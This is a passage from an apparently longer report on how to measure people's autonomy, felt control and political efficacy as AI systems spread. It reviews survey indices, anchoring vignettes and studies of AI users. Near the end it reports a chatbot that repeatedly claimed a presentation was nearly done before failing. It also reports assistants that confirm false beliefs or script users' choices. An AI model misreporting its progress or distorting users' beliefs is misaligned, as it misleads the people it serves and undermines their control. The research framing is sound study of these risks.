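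Tests of this kind can't measure slow changes. Le and colleagues' participants spent a few minutes with Bobby, whereas Dev has had his assistant for years. If people's ratings fall when they start using a system and recover once it becomes routine, a yearly survey would record the recovery as a return of control, though people might only have got used to the system.

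## Felt autonomy and control over one's life

A sense-of-agency rating records whether people feel that they caused an action, but not why they took it. An insurance clerk whose manager insists that she draft letters with an AI tool may feel in control of every letter and still resent having to work that way. Psychologists who study motivation ask about such reasons, and development researchers have turned the psychologists' questions into an index for household surveys. International surveys more often ask one general question about how much control people have over their lives.

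### Acting for reasons one endorses

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci developed, calls people autonomous when they act willingly, for reasons they endorse. Vaz, Pratley and Alkire (2015), in *Measuring Women's Autonomy in Chad Using the Relative Autonomy Index*, describe five types of motivation, which run from the most controlled to the most autonomous. The clerk could have any of them:

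| Motivation | Why the person acts | Why the clerk might use the AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| External | Other people or circumstances force them | Her manager checks that she does |
| Introjected | To please others or avoid blame | She is afraid of looking slow |
| Identified | They value the goal | Customers get their answers sooner |
| Integrated | It fits their values and identity as a whole | She sees herself as someone who works with the best tools |
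| Intrinsic | They enjoy it | She likes trying out new phrasings |

In this theory, the opposite of autonomy is being controlled by something one does not endorse, which is not the same as depending on others. A teenager whose parents leave him to look after himself is independent but may have had no say in it. A person can also rely on others autonomously. Gram, Morrison and colleagues (2016) point out in *Validating an Agency-based Tool for Measuring Women's Empowerment* that people may freely defer to others on matters that don't interest them or that others understand better. This is one reason to prefer questions about motives to questions about who decides. *The long-term impact of community mobilisation through participatory women's groups*, a follow-up to a trial in Nepal, chose questions about motives because questions about who decides also count powers that people have but do not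 value.

### A score from −9 to 9

The Relative Autonomy Index measures motivational autonomy in one area of life at a time, such as paid work or health. In the version that Vaz, Alkire and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Autonomy*, tested in Bangladesh, interviewers ask how far three motives lie behind the person's actions in that area:

- avoiding punishment or gaining a reward (external, E);
- avoiding blame or being well spoken of (introjected, I);
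- the person's own values or interests (autonomous, A).

Each answer runs from 1, "never true", to 4, "always true". Where a survey has several questions about one type of motive, researchers average the answers first. The index is then

RAI = 3A − I − 2E

The highest possible score is 3 × 4 − 1 − 2 × 1 = 9 and the lowest is 3 × 1 − 4 − 2 × 4 = −9. The weights add up to zero, so people who give the same answer to every item score 0. This helps with respondents who agree with whatever the interviewer reads out.

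The Chad paper gives the example of Miriam, who works in a factory because her family pushed her to and she needs the salary. She finds the work dangerous and boring. She scores 4 on external motives, 3 on introjected and 1 on autonomous, so her index is 3 × 1 − 3 − 2 × 4 = −8.

Suppose a colleague needs the salary just as much but loves the work and doesn't care what her family thinks. Her index is 3 × 4 − 1 − 2 × 4 = 3. If she inherited enough money to work for pleasure alone, her index would rise to 9, even though she already endorsed her work. Counting pay as a form of control is therefore questionable, and the survey data raise the same doubt.

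### Tests in Chad and Bangladesh

The 2012 Chad survey asked 6,232 women and 3,365 men about up to eight areas, including housework, jobs and large purchases. Vaz and colleagues expected the answers to form three groups, one for each type of motive, but found only two, because people did not distinguish between outside pressure and the wish to avoid blame. A simpler index that combined both kinds of pressure into one score ranked people almost identically to the original, with a correlation of at least 0.95 in every area.

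The statement about getting a reward or benefit did not work as intended. In several areas, people's answers to it correlated with their answers about their own values rather than those about pressure, so Vaz and colleagues left it out of the scores for jobs, purchases and groups.

In Bangladesh, a survey of 5,500 rural households in 2011–12 asked about 13 areas, and the answers about farming formed three groups: external motives, fear of blame, and autonomous motives. Among men, external motives and fear of blame went together and had little connection with autonomous motives. Among women, in five areas of economic activity, external motives were more closely linked to autonomous motives than to fear of blame. Women may have come to share the norms that constrain them, or may value work that they also do for money. Either way, the same score may mean different things for a man and a woman.

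Both studies found that education was a poor substitute for the index, which suggests that the index adds information. The index also had little to do with power. In Bangladesh, its correlation with whether people made the decisions in an area, or felt they could if they wanted to, was 0.1 or lower in nearly every area. In Chad, it had no significant correlation with where people placed themselves on a ladder of power.

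In Bangladesh, people answered only about areas in which they made decisions. The same rule would cause problems in a study of delegation. Dev no longer makes decisions about his money, so he would have no score for it, and the average would cover only people who still manage their own. That average could stay level, or even rise, while more people handed over their budgeting.

The Chad survey partly avoided this by also asking people why they did *not* have a job, make large purchases or belong to a group. These questions seem to have been harder to answer. Of eligible women without a job, 18% did not complete the questions, compared with 12% of women with one. Vaz and colleagues suspect that people may never have consciously sought to be in these situations, and recommend interviews to check what the answers mean. A similar problem would arise with AI systems, because many people never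 decided to let a phone pick their route or a feed pick their news.

### What respondents in Nepal had in mind

Gram and colleagues tested the index on married women in rural Nepal. They surveyed 511 women, then asked seven others to explain their answers aloud, revised the questionnaire and surveyed another 509. The women could describe their motives without difficulty, but several statements did not mean to them what the researchers intended:

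- One of the two possible translations of "enjoy" suggests fun and the other a general sense of goodness. Women vigorously denied that their work was fun but readily agreed that it was good.
- Nobody understood the word for "valuable". The replacement, "necessary", made sense to them but lost part of the meaning.
- Everyone took "punished" to mean scolded, so several statements about pressure amounted to the same question.
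- Women who took "other people tell me to" to mean neighbours tended to disagree with it, while those who thought of their family tended to agree.

The numerical results are harder to reconcile with the theory, which puts outside pressure and personal values at opposite ends of a scale. In Nepal, scores for the two had a correlation of 0.64. Women with less education and less say over large purchases scored higher on both. Gram and colleagues suspect that some women had come to endorse what others imposed on them, and warn that high scores on inner motives may reflect "internalized oppression" rather than freedom.

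A more mundane explanation is that some women agreed with everything. Differences between interviewers accounted for 48% of the variation in scores for inner motives and 20% of that in the index. Women also scored lower on the index when another household member was present. But the link between the two kinds of motive remained after allowing for the interviewer and for who was listening.

The most recent version of the index, in Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta's *Developing an Instrument to Measure Autonomy* (2026), is for better-off married women in Delhi, whose households earned at least 75,000 rupees a month, about $1,050 at the time. It keeps housework, jobs and large purchases from the Chad survey and adds matters such as living with in-laws, asking permission to go out and attending kitty parties, which are women's savings clubs. In a 2018 survey of 600 households, 33% of the women scored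 low in autonomy, 46% medium and 21% high. Among women with government jobs, 33% scored high, compared with 10% of women without paid work. Even in these comfortable households, women cooked and asked permission to go out mainly because of external pressure.

The Delhi scores are not comparable with the Oxford ones. Prasad-Aleyamma and Dutta used an answer scale from 1 to 5 and weights of −3, −2 and +3. If they averaged the answers for each type of motive, as the Oxford studies did, a woman who chose the middle answer throughout would score 3 × 3 − 2 × 3 − 3 × 3 = −6, which falls on the "controlled" side. By the Oxford formula she would score 0. Gram and colleagues used another set of weights, −4, −2 and +3. Changes in the index over time, or differences between countries, are meaningful only if researchers use the same answer scale and weights.

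### Scores for people who use AI systems

Suppose interviewers asked each of the five people and the clerk the Bangladesh questions about one matter. The answers below are invented but plausible.

| | External | Introjected | Autonomous | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, contracts | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Ben, approvals | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| Carla, films | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Dev, money | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
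| Elif, official letters, before the system | 3 | 4 | 1 | −7 |
| Elif, official letters, now | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| Clerk, before the AI tool | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Clerk, now that she has to use it | 4 | 3 | 2 | −5 |

Ana's high score is correct, and here the measure does better than a count of decisions, which would have given her a lower score for delegating. Elif's rise is also correct, because she used to sign papers to keep her relatives happy and now acts on her own reasons, even though she relies on a system to read her letters.

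The index is designed to detect losses like the clerk's 12-point fall. Such losses would appear wherever people use AI under pressure, for example because an employer measures their use, colleagues expect instant replies, or a public office accepts applications only through a chatbot. They could be large, and logs of what people do would not show them.

The index would miss losses that people accept willingly, even when they answer sincerely. Carla likes the films she picks, and Dev wants his assistant to handle his money. *Organising Concepts of 'Women's Empowerment' for Measurement* describes the index as taking a backward-looking view of freedom and the power ladder as taking a forward-looking one. Dev's reasons for what he did last month don't show what he could do next month without the service.

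The two-week failure might change Dev's answers, because he now knows that he has no alternative, and Vaz and colleagues count force of circumstances as external motivation. If an interviewer asked how far he uses the assistant because he has to, he might answer 4, which would lower his index to 3. But the Bangladesh question mentions only punishment and reward, and in Nepal, answering that circumstances left no choice added nothing to the score.

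Ben fits self-determination theory's category of "amotivated" people, who do not act at all or only go through the motions without reflection. A survey could include a statement such as "I approve these requests without really thinking about why". But Ben would have to notice this about himself, and he could as easily answer that he approves the requests because he values having his contracts in order.

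### One question about a whole life

The World Values Survey, which has interviewed people around the world since the 1980s, asks about control over life in general. Its question, as quoted in Exploring the Problem Space (2022), contrasts people who feel they have "completely free choice and control over their lives" with people who feel that what they do "has no real effect". Respondents rate their own freedom of choice and control from 1 ("none at all") to 10 ("a great deal").

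The question covers both the freedom to choose and the effect of one's choices, and a person can have one without the other. Carla chooses freely, but from a list. Before Elif had her system, her main trouble was that her choices had no effect. Each of them would have to decide which part of the question to answer.

World Values Survey's *How much freedom of choice and control* (2024) lists how many people in Taiwan gave each answer in 2019. The World Values Survey asked the same question in Malaysia in 2018, and in the same year the World Values Survey asked 1,200 people in Iraq. Adding up the answers gives the following:

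| | People | Average | Answered 5 or lower | Answered 7 or lower | Answered 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 1,223 | 7.3 | 19% | 47% | 17% |
| Malaysia | 1,313 | 7.2 | 18% | 52% | 10% |
| Iraq | 1,200 | 6.8 | 30% | 58% | 15% |

The share of people counted as lacking control over their lives depends on the cut-off. With a cut-off at 5, the share is slightly smaller in Malaysia than in Taiwan, but with a cut-off at 7 it is larger. The United Nations' Human Development Report for 2023/24 estimated that half of the world's people feel they have no control or only limited control over their lives. In these three countries, about half of the answers fall in that range only if a 7 counts as limited control, and a person who answers 7 may well feel mostly in charge.

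Gallup's World Poll asks whether people are satisfied or dissatisfied with their freedom to choose what they do with their lives. Because there are only two main answers, a person can go from delighted to barely satisfied without changing their answer. The question also measures satisfaction, so it can miss a loss of control in someone who remains satisfied.

These general questions are cheap to repeat, and the three national surveys above predate today's AI assistants, so they can serve as a baseline. Our World in Data's *Self-reported freedom* (2026) tracks national averages from the Global Flourishing Study, an international survey whose first wave took place mostly in 2023. But an average can hide some people's losses when other people gain. The answers also reflect health, money, marriage and politics, any of which could mask the effect of an AI system that handles someone's bills.

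Some survey questions ask specifically about control over AI. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that a majority of US adults say they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. Six in 10 want more, according to the title of Pew's *6 in 10 Americans say they would like more control* (2025). These answers probably concern AI that banks, employers and websites use on people as much as AI that people use themselves. Ana could truthfully report little control over whether her bank uses AI and full control over her own assistant.

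### The agency that AI users want

Iyer, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Agency*, asked a nationally representative sample of American users of generative AI what they want from it. They distinguish people's stated long-term aspirations from immediate desires, which people often regret acting on. They also separate *outcome control*, meaning what a person can get done, from *process control*, meaning how far the person can shape what the AI system does. Users mostly wanted help finishing tasks, finding information and learning, and these were the areas where they mostly reported benefits. Social and emotional benefits were less common. People who felt more able to shape the system's output also felt more in control of the experience and reported larger gains in what they could do.

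Asking about both kinds of control is better than using a single rating, because Dev might report large gains in what gets done but little say in how. The link between the two is weaker evidence, since the same people reported both, and skilled or optimistic users may rate everything higher. The gains are also those people have while using the system, and Beacock (2026) warns in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* that such gains may not turn into lasting capacity.

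In a January 2025 survey of 500 American users of AI chatbots, the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2025) found that 33% had felt they were becoming too dependent on chatbots for answers instead of thinking things through, and 21% had felt manipulated. Some people probably reported both. The figures count people who had these feelings at some point, so they cannot show how many had lost anything. But they suggest that asking about dependence can draw out worries that a general question about control might not.

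Iyer and colleagues' emphasis on aspirations suggests also asking people who have handed over a task whether they want to remain able to do it themselves. If Ana doesn't care about comparing telephone tariffs, losing the skill would matter little to her. If Dev said he wants to be able to run his own budget, his answer would conflict with what happened when the service failed, however content he is with the assistant.

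## Political efficacy

People can run their own households well and still have no say in the laws they live under, or in whether the tax office lets software judge their returns. Political efficacy is people's sense that what they do affects politics, or at least could. Campbell, Gurin and Miller introduced the idea in a 1954 book on the 1952 US presidential election, and political scientists have asked about it since.

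Researchers have since split the concept into internal efficacy, the belief that one can understand politics well enough to take part, and external efficacy, the belief that government responds to people like oneself. George Balch showed in the 1970s that answers to survey questions separate along this line, though the two beliefs are closely related. A veteran campaigner may be sure that she understands politics but also sure that no minister will listen to her, while her neighbour may find politics baffling and still trust the government to look after him. Some theorists who favour rule by elites think the neighbour's combination is the best one for a stable democracy. Dev has a similar attitude towards his assistant, so high external efficacy does not by itself show that a person has any control.

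### The standard questions

The longest series comes from the American National Election Studies (ANES), which have surveyed Americans around elections since 1948 and asked some of their efficacy questions from 1952 to 2024. In Britain, the *Questionnaire Module Main Survey* for Understanding Society, which surveys the same households each year, borrows from ANES. The European Social Survey and the OECD's Trust Survey use a question of their own.

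| Statement or question | Kind | Asked by |
|---|---|---|
| People like me don't have any say about what the government does | External | ANES |
| Public officials don't care much what people like me think | External | ANES, Understanding Society |
| Politics is too complicated for a person like me (in substance) | Internal | ANES |
| I consider myself to be well qualified to participate in politics | Internal | Understanding Society |
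| I think I am better informed about politics than most people | Internal | Understanding Society |
| How far does the political system allow people like you a say in what government does? (in substance) | External | European Social Survey, OECD |

The item about being better informed than most people would work badly as AI systems spread. If chatbots improved everyone's understanding of politics equally, nobody would become better informed relative to others, so answers to the item should stay the same.

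ANES combines its two external statements into an index from 0 to 100. Agreeing with a statement scores 0, disagreeing scores 100, choosing neither scores 50, and the index is the average (codebook entry *INDEX- EXTERNAL EFFICACY ITEMS*). ANES added the neutral answer only in 1988. If a fifth of respondents switched from agreeing with both statements to choosing the neutral answer for both, the national average would rise by 10 points, even if no one's beliefs had changed.

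According to *Public Offices Don't Care*, a website that charts the ANES data, the statement about officials used to begin "I don't think public officials care much". The shorter wording in the table appeared in 1990 and has been permanent since 1994. Interview methods have also changed. ANES (2026) lists face-to-face and online interviews for 2012 and 2016, online, telephone and video interviews for 2020, and all four for 2024. ANES handled a change in the wording of the question about how complicated politics is well, because the old and new versions overlap from 2008 to 2012 and researchers can compare them before joining the two series.

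Even with these problems, the long decline in external efficacy looks too large to be an artefact. In the early ANES surveys, more than 90% of college graduates disagreed that people like them had no say. Pew Research Center asked US adults about a similar statement, that elected officials don't care what people like them think. About 55% agreed in the early 2000s and 85% in 2023, according to American Democracy Minute. AI assistants became common only at the end of that period, so most of the increase must have other causes, and any effect of AI would be in addition to those.

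These figures also leave little room for further increases, because if 85% already agree, the share can rise by at most 15 points, however much influence people lose. The blog post *I don't make the rules, part 2* (2021) addresses the same problem at the other end of the scale by plotting the logarithm of the ratio of disagreement to agreement. On that scale, a move from 90% to 95% is about as large as a move from 50% to 68%, because each roughly doubles the ratio. This magnifies small changes near 0% and 100%, but also the sampling error there.

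### Why Chinese respondents reported more say than Mexicans

Two people with the same political influence may describe it differently. Sen noticed this problem in reports of illness. Kerala has the highest literacy and longest lives in India, yet its people report the most illness, while people in Bihar, with short lives and poor medical facilities, report the least. *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2004) quotes this example and shows that reports of political efficacy have the same problem.

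In June 2002, interviewers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to address issues that interested them. Answers ranged from "no say at all" to "unlimited say". The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexicans, although Mexican voters had recently removed the ruling party in an election that observers judged free and fair, and nothing similar had happened in China.

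The interviewers had also read out five short stories, known as anchoring vignettes, about people without clean drinking water. From most to least influence, they were:

- Alison, whose neighbours back an opposition candidate who is about to win and has promised to fix the problem;
- Imelda, who is collecting signatures for a petition to the parties;
- Jane, who thinks a vote for the opposition is pointless because the government is certain to win;
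- Toshiro, whose local leaders could help but put industry first;
- Moses, who can't vote, thinks nobody in government cares, and suffers in silence.

Respondents rated each person's say on the scale they had used for themselves. As with MAGNET's invented couples, two respondents who rate Moses differently are using the scale differently. The correction then works as follows:

1. Put the vignettes in order, from least to most influence.
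2. For each respondent, find where their rating of themselves falls among their own ratings of the vignettes.
3. Replace the original answer with that position. With three vignettes there are seven positions: 1 is below the lowest vignette, 2 is level with it, 3 is between the lowest and the middle one, and so on up to 7, above the highest.
4. Compare respondents by their positions.

In this invented example, Li lives in China and Rosa in Mexico, and they rate only three of the five characters.

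| | Own say | Moses | Jane | Alison | Corrected position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 (level with Moses) |
| Rosa | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 (level with Jane) |

Li reports having more say than Rosa does, but Li describes even Moses's situation as having "some say", while Rosa uses those words only for Alison's. Once their answers are corrected for this difference, Rosa has more say than Li.

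If the steps on the answer scale are equally far apart, the same idea fits into a formula:

corrected say = (own rating − rating of Moses) / (rating of Alison − rating of Moses)

This puts Moses at 0 and Alison at 1 for everyone. Li scores (3 − 3) / (5 − 3) = 0 and Rosa scores (2 − 1) / (3 − 1) = 0.5.

The correction reversed the order of the two countries in the real data. Forty percent of the Chinese respondents rated their own say below that of Moses.

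The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that respondents use the scale in the same way for themselves as for the characters. This would fail if, for instance, someone who feels inferior demands more of herself than of the characters before she claims "a lot of say". The second is that all respondents understand each story in the same way. King and colleagues meant influence through elections, but a respondent may think of personal connections. According to *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, using pictures doesn't solve the problem of differing interpretations, at least in health surveys, although respondents tell the pictures apart more easily than the texts and finish sooner.

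King and colleagues had no independent measure of how much say people actually had, so their evidence for the correction is that its results agree with what they knew about the two political systems. Stories about elections may also have lowered the Chinese scores, because a villager who gets things done by knowing an official has no similar character to compare himself with. Tied ratings also lose information. If Rosa had given Moses, Jane and herself a 2, her corrected position could be anything from 2 to 4. Reading out five stories takes time, but a statistical model lets researchers read them to only part of the sample and use those answers to correct the rest.

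Vignettes would be useful for tracking the effects of AI because people's standards can differ between years as well as between countries. If people rated Moses's say in government higher in 2035 than in 2026, they would have come to expect less from government, and a steady average rating of their own say would hide a decline in it.

### A British experiment on AI in public offices

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how reading about AI in public offices changes people's feeling of control. They recruited people in the UK from an online panel and kept the 1,198 who passed attention checks. Each participant read one description each of tax administration, welfare applications and bail decisions, in random order, and answered the same questions after each, giving 3,594 sets of ratings.

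Each description came in one of five versions, assigned at random. In the first, people do the work as they do now, with delays and mistakes. In the second, an AI system does it faster, more cheaply or more consistently. The other three repeat this favourable account and then add a problem:

- *dependency*: the office has lost the staff or the skill to work without the system;
- *contestability*: citizens can hardly challenge its decisions;
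- *assessability*: nobody outside the manufacturer knows how it decides.

Two statements measured the loss of control, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first was "In this country, we are losing control over the important decisions of government". The other claimed that "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control", which is close to the general questions about control over one's life. Two more statements measured trust, in the government's good intentions and in its ability to make quick and good decisions. The averages were:

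| Description | Trust in government | Feeling of lost control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.21 | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.71 | 4.50 |
| AI, benefits and dependency | 2.70 | 5.43 |
| AI, benefits and contestability | 2.76 | 5.36 |
| AI, benefits and assessability | 2.66 | 5.43 |

The favourable description raised both trust and the feeling of lost control. Trust probably rose partly because one of the two statements used to measure it is about quick decisions, and the description promised speed. The feeling of lost control rose by 0.36 points, about a quarter of a standard deviation, the usual spread of answers between people. Wuttke and colleagues call this rise robust across the three policy areas, which is a little generous because it was 0.35 for tax and 0.43 for bail but 0.23 for welfare, where it fell just short of conventional statistical significance.

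A pre-test with 301 other people suggests why a favourable description might make people feel less in control. Those who read it agreed more strongly, by 0.81 points, that the government could no longer function without AI, even though the text had not mentioned dependence. They seem to have inferred that an office which hands over its routine work may be unable to take it back. The version that stated this danger explicitly raised agreement by 1.57 points.

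The three critical versions had much larger effects, between 0.84 and 0.89 standard deviations. The share of people scoring above the midpoint for lost control was 45.4% among those who read about human officials and 81.6% among those who read about dependency. The texts were blunt, and the tax version on contestability included a complaint about decisions by "an anonymous machine", while one of the statements that followed was about "anonymous forces". The other critical versions had effects just as large, so this shared wording can't explain most of the result.

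It matters more that the descriptions were imaginary. Everyone in the experiment lived under the same government and had the same real influence over it before and after reading, yet reading a text for half a minute moved their answers by most of a standard deviation. Wuttke and colleagues see a risk of "failure by success" in this result, in which AI first wins trust by working well and governments later lose legitimacy as people learn what it involves. The result is partly good news for measurement, because people do report less control when they know that an office can't work without its AI system or can't explain it. However, the answers would not show which problem was the cause, because the averages for the three problems are almost the same.

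### Dutch users of recommender systems

Wan, Araujo and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling Informed and Feeling Heard*, found the opposite relationship among people who use AI systems themselves. They surveyed a representative sample of 2,930 people in the Netherlands about their use of recommender systems on seven digital platforms. Frequent users reported both higher internal and higher external efficacy.

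Frequent users of the platforms thought they came across more political information, and this perception was associated with a stronger belief in their own political competence (internal efficacy). They also thought the opinions they saw were closer to their own, which was associated with a stronger belief that the political system responds to people like them. Internal efficacy varied with whether people used recommendations for news, trends or brands, or avoided them, even after Wan and colleagues controlled for the amount of platform use.

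A survey at one point in time can't show that recommendations raise political efficacy. People who already follow politics closely probably use news feeds more, and confident people may notice more agreement around them. If recommendations do have this effect, the gain in internal efficacy could be real, provided users learned something, but the gain in external efficacy would have little to do with government. A feed that narrowed Carla's sources to mostly people who agree with her might raise her external efficacy score by convincing her that the country thinks as she does and that politicians must take notice, even though no politician had done anything differently.

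The British and Dutch findings are compatible. The British participants read about AI that an office uses on them, while the Dutch participants reported on systems they had chosen to use, whose influence is seldom disclosed. In both cases, efficacy varied with what people noticed. Research on elections also focuses on what people notice. After the 2024 European Parliament elections, Fitzpatrick and von Nostitz's *The Deep Fake Within* used a new set of survey questions to study efficacy alongside people's perceptions of AI in the campaign, which may be far from what the parties did.

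### What efficacy questions would register

Influence can shift unnoticed for years. The Dutch tax authority used a biased algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused thousands of families, a scandal that brought down the government in 2021. Families who received a demand for money knew that something was wrong, but hardly anyone outside the authority knew that an algorithm had helped to pick them. An efficacy survey could have recorded the accused families' anger at the time. Among everyone else, it would have recorded only the effect of news coverage, years after the authority began using the algorithm. A country where the press investigates such systems might therefore show a steeper fall in efficacy than one where nobody investigates them.

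Efficacy questions would give mixed results for the five people. Elif's scores should rightly rise on both kinds of efficacy, because she can now read what public offices send her and has seen one correct a mistake. Ben's approvals concern insurance and don't affect what he thinks of politicians. Dev's scores may rise misleadingly, because his assistant handles the authorities so smoothly that they seem responsive to people like him, though he could no longer deal with them himself. The questions would thus miss the losses of Ben, Carla and Dev, and might even show Carla and Dev gaining. Ana's score would correctly stay level, but so would the score of almost anyone who hands over only private matters.

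The questions are better suited to the loss that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which citizens matter less to the state. None of the other measures so far covers that loss. More specific questions should be added, and one of Wuttke and colleagues' pre-test items is a good model. Respondents rate how far they agree that people who feel the state has treated them unfairly could effectively challenge its decision. Readers of the contestability version agreed 0.90 points less than readers of the version with human officials. Dev might still agree because his assistant would write the appeal, so interviewers would have to ask whether he could challenge the decision without it.

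Researchers can also check such answers against the offices' records of appeals. The number of appeals alone would be misleading, since it falls both when decisions improve and when people give up. The share of appeals that a human official examines and the success rate of those appeals are more informative. If the share examined by an official dropped from 60% to 10% after an office introduced an AI system, citizens would have largely lost one way of influencing the office, even if surveys showed no change in how they felt.

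## Why self-reports can stay high while control falls

Most citizens never see how a public office reaches its decisions, so a survey can easily miss a loss of influence over it. Dev has his own money in front of him every day, and his answers might still not fall. The argument for this runs as follows:

1. People judge how much control they have against a standard, which is the amount of control they consider normal.
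2. The standard adjusts to circumstances, so people who have less control come to expect less.
3. People easily take convenience for control, because in both cases things go as they wish with little effort.
4. So the control a person reports can hold steady or rise while their actual control falls.

A lower standard and greater convenience work separately, and either could hide a loss. A simple invented model shows how they combine. Suppose someone who has exactly as much control as they expect answers 5 on a scale from 0 to 10, and

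reported control = 5 + (actual control + convenience) − standard

| | Actual control | Convenience felt as control | Standard | Reported control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dev, five years ago | 7 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Dev, now | 4 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Elif, before the system | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Elif, now | 5 | 1 | 5 | 6 |

Dev and Elif give the same answer today, although his actual control has fallen by three points and hers has risen by four. Dev's answer has not changed because his standard has dropped by two points and convenience makes up the other point. Elif's answer has risen by only two points because she now expects more. Adjusting standards can therefore hide gains as well as losses.

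### Sour grapes and small mercies

The second premise comes from the literature on adaptive preferences, which are wants and standards that adjust to what a person can get. The social theorist Jon Elster named his 1983 book *Sour Grapes* after the fable of a fox that can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. In Elster's account, people adjust this way without noticing, and it relieves the frustration of wanting something out of reach. He contrasts this with deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might. Ana did something like that deliberate training when she decided that comparing telephone tariffs was not worth her evenings.

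Sen applied a similar idea to poverty. He argued that people deprived for a long time learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems realistic. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were generally worse off.

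Elster's fox changes what it wants, whereas Sen's widows seem to have changed what they counted as good health. The argument about Dev depends on the second kind of change. If he stopped wanting to run his own budget, he could be content and still accurately report that he has little control over it. His answer would be wrong only if he came to call his present situation "a lot of control". Anchoring vignettes are designed to detect this kind of difference in standards.

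Sen's examples also involve conditions that lasted most of a lifetime. Dev lost his ability within five years and remembers having had it, so his standard may not have fallen as far. How quickly people's standards of control adjust is an empirical question, and the case for the second premise is much weaker if they take decades to adjust.

### Daily users who feel more capable

Beacock and co-authors studied 51 people in New York, Berlin and Singapore between April and July 2025. The main participants all used a chatbot every day. They recorded short videos about three recent uses, then gave interviews of about two hours in their homes or offices. The researchers also interviewed some of them together with a friend or relative, and spoke to 12 participants again later.

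Participants most often reported that AI had made them more able to shape their lives. They described gains in completing tasks, thinking clearly, handling emotions, dealing with other people and, least often, finding their way through institutions. One parent, whose gain resembles Elif's, learned enough about autism to judge whether the specialists available for a son were any good. Another, who worked in budgeting, valued the time AI saved her because she could take two-hour lunches with colleagues. More free time helps with nearly any goal, so this may be a real gain in agency. But she would enjoy the lunches just as much if she were losing the ability to do the work herself.

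Failures hardly changed these favorable views of AI. A business owner asked a chatbot to build a presentation for investors, and it repeatedly told her it was nearly finished. Ten hours before the meeting it failed, and she had to make the presentation herself. She kept using it because she felt that AI had taken her from 60% of her potential to more than 80% and had helped her leave a religious cult.

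People with unstable lives, who had little money or few people to rely on, reported the largest gains. Chatbots may have given the most help to those who had the least, or people used to little control may have been more easily impressed. A man in his twenties who had grown up feeling in charge of his life reported no gain, which fits both explanations.

One participant's standard rose instead to match ChatGPT's output, so she felt less capable. She kept revising emails with ChatGPT because she believed that whatever it wrote was better than anything she could write, and then blamed herself for wasting time. The second premise therefore does not imply that people who rely on AI will always feel in control.

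Many who reported gains also feared losing skills. A man who used AI for data analysis caught himself wanting to ask a chatbot to do a simple sum and worried that he was "getting dumb". His answer to a single question about control would have reflected his satisfaction or his worry, depending on which was on his mind.

The study is consistent with the argument but does not confirm it, because nobody measured what participants could do before or after they began using AI. Beacock and co-authors, whose work Google funded, say some of the gains may be illusory. They also recruited heavy users, so the sample left out people who had felt a loss and stopped using chatbots.

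### What users approve of

The conversation study by Sharma and colleagues provides evidence from people's reactions at the time. It records the potential for disempowerment in users' beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, an assistant may confirm a delusion, decide for a user what is right or wrong, or write the message that the user sends to a partner.

The classification worked in steps:

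1. A small language model discarded conversations with no bearing on the question, such as routine coding help. About 110,000 of the 1.5 million remained.
2. A larger model rated each remaining conversation as "none", "mild", "moderate" or "severe" on the three kinds of potential, following written criteria.
3. It also rated four conditions that may make harm more likely: vulnerability, emotional attachment, dependence on the assistant and treating it as an authority.
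4. Where the potential was moderate or severe, it looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as a user expressing regret or acting on a false belief.
5. Models then grouped similar conversations and summarised each group, so that researchers did not have to read users' messages.

In its summary, Anthropic estimates that roughly one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 conversations have the potential for severe disempowerment, depending on whether it concerns beliefs, value judgements or actions. It measured approval separately, on more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

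| Distortion of | Severe potential | Signs that it occurred | Approval where potential was moderate or severe | Approval where it seemed to have occurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 1,300 | About 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | None found | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 | Above average | Below average |

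Users approved of conversations less often than average when they seemed to have acted on distorted values or sent messages that were not really their own. Some wrote that they should have trusted their intuition. But users who had adopted a false belief and acted on it still approved of the conversation more often than average, and most kept believing it.

This pattern supports the view that people's ratings fall when they notice a loss. However, the drop for actions results partly from the method, because the classifier often relied on the user's regret to identify a distorted action, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The drop for value judgements is even weaker evidence, because the one-week sample contained no such cases and Sharma and colleagues could find no confirmed example on which to check that classifier.

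The other ratings are imperfect too. The model's severity level exactly matched one person's labels in 74% of 50 conversations. The first filter also discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale, so the rates in the table are probably somewhat low.

A thumbs-up also doesn't measure control, because someone can approve of a conversation for being kind or quick. Sharma and colleagues allow that many people may want to defer. Users generally asked for the verdicts and scripts they received, with questions such as whether they were in the wrong or what they should write. Disempowerment potential was most common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, and was below 1% in software development. Dev's requests about bills would look like routine help. He would have no reason to tell the assistant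 that he depends on it, and a study of single conversations could not compare him with himself five years ago.

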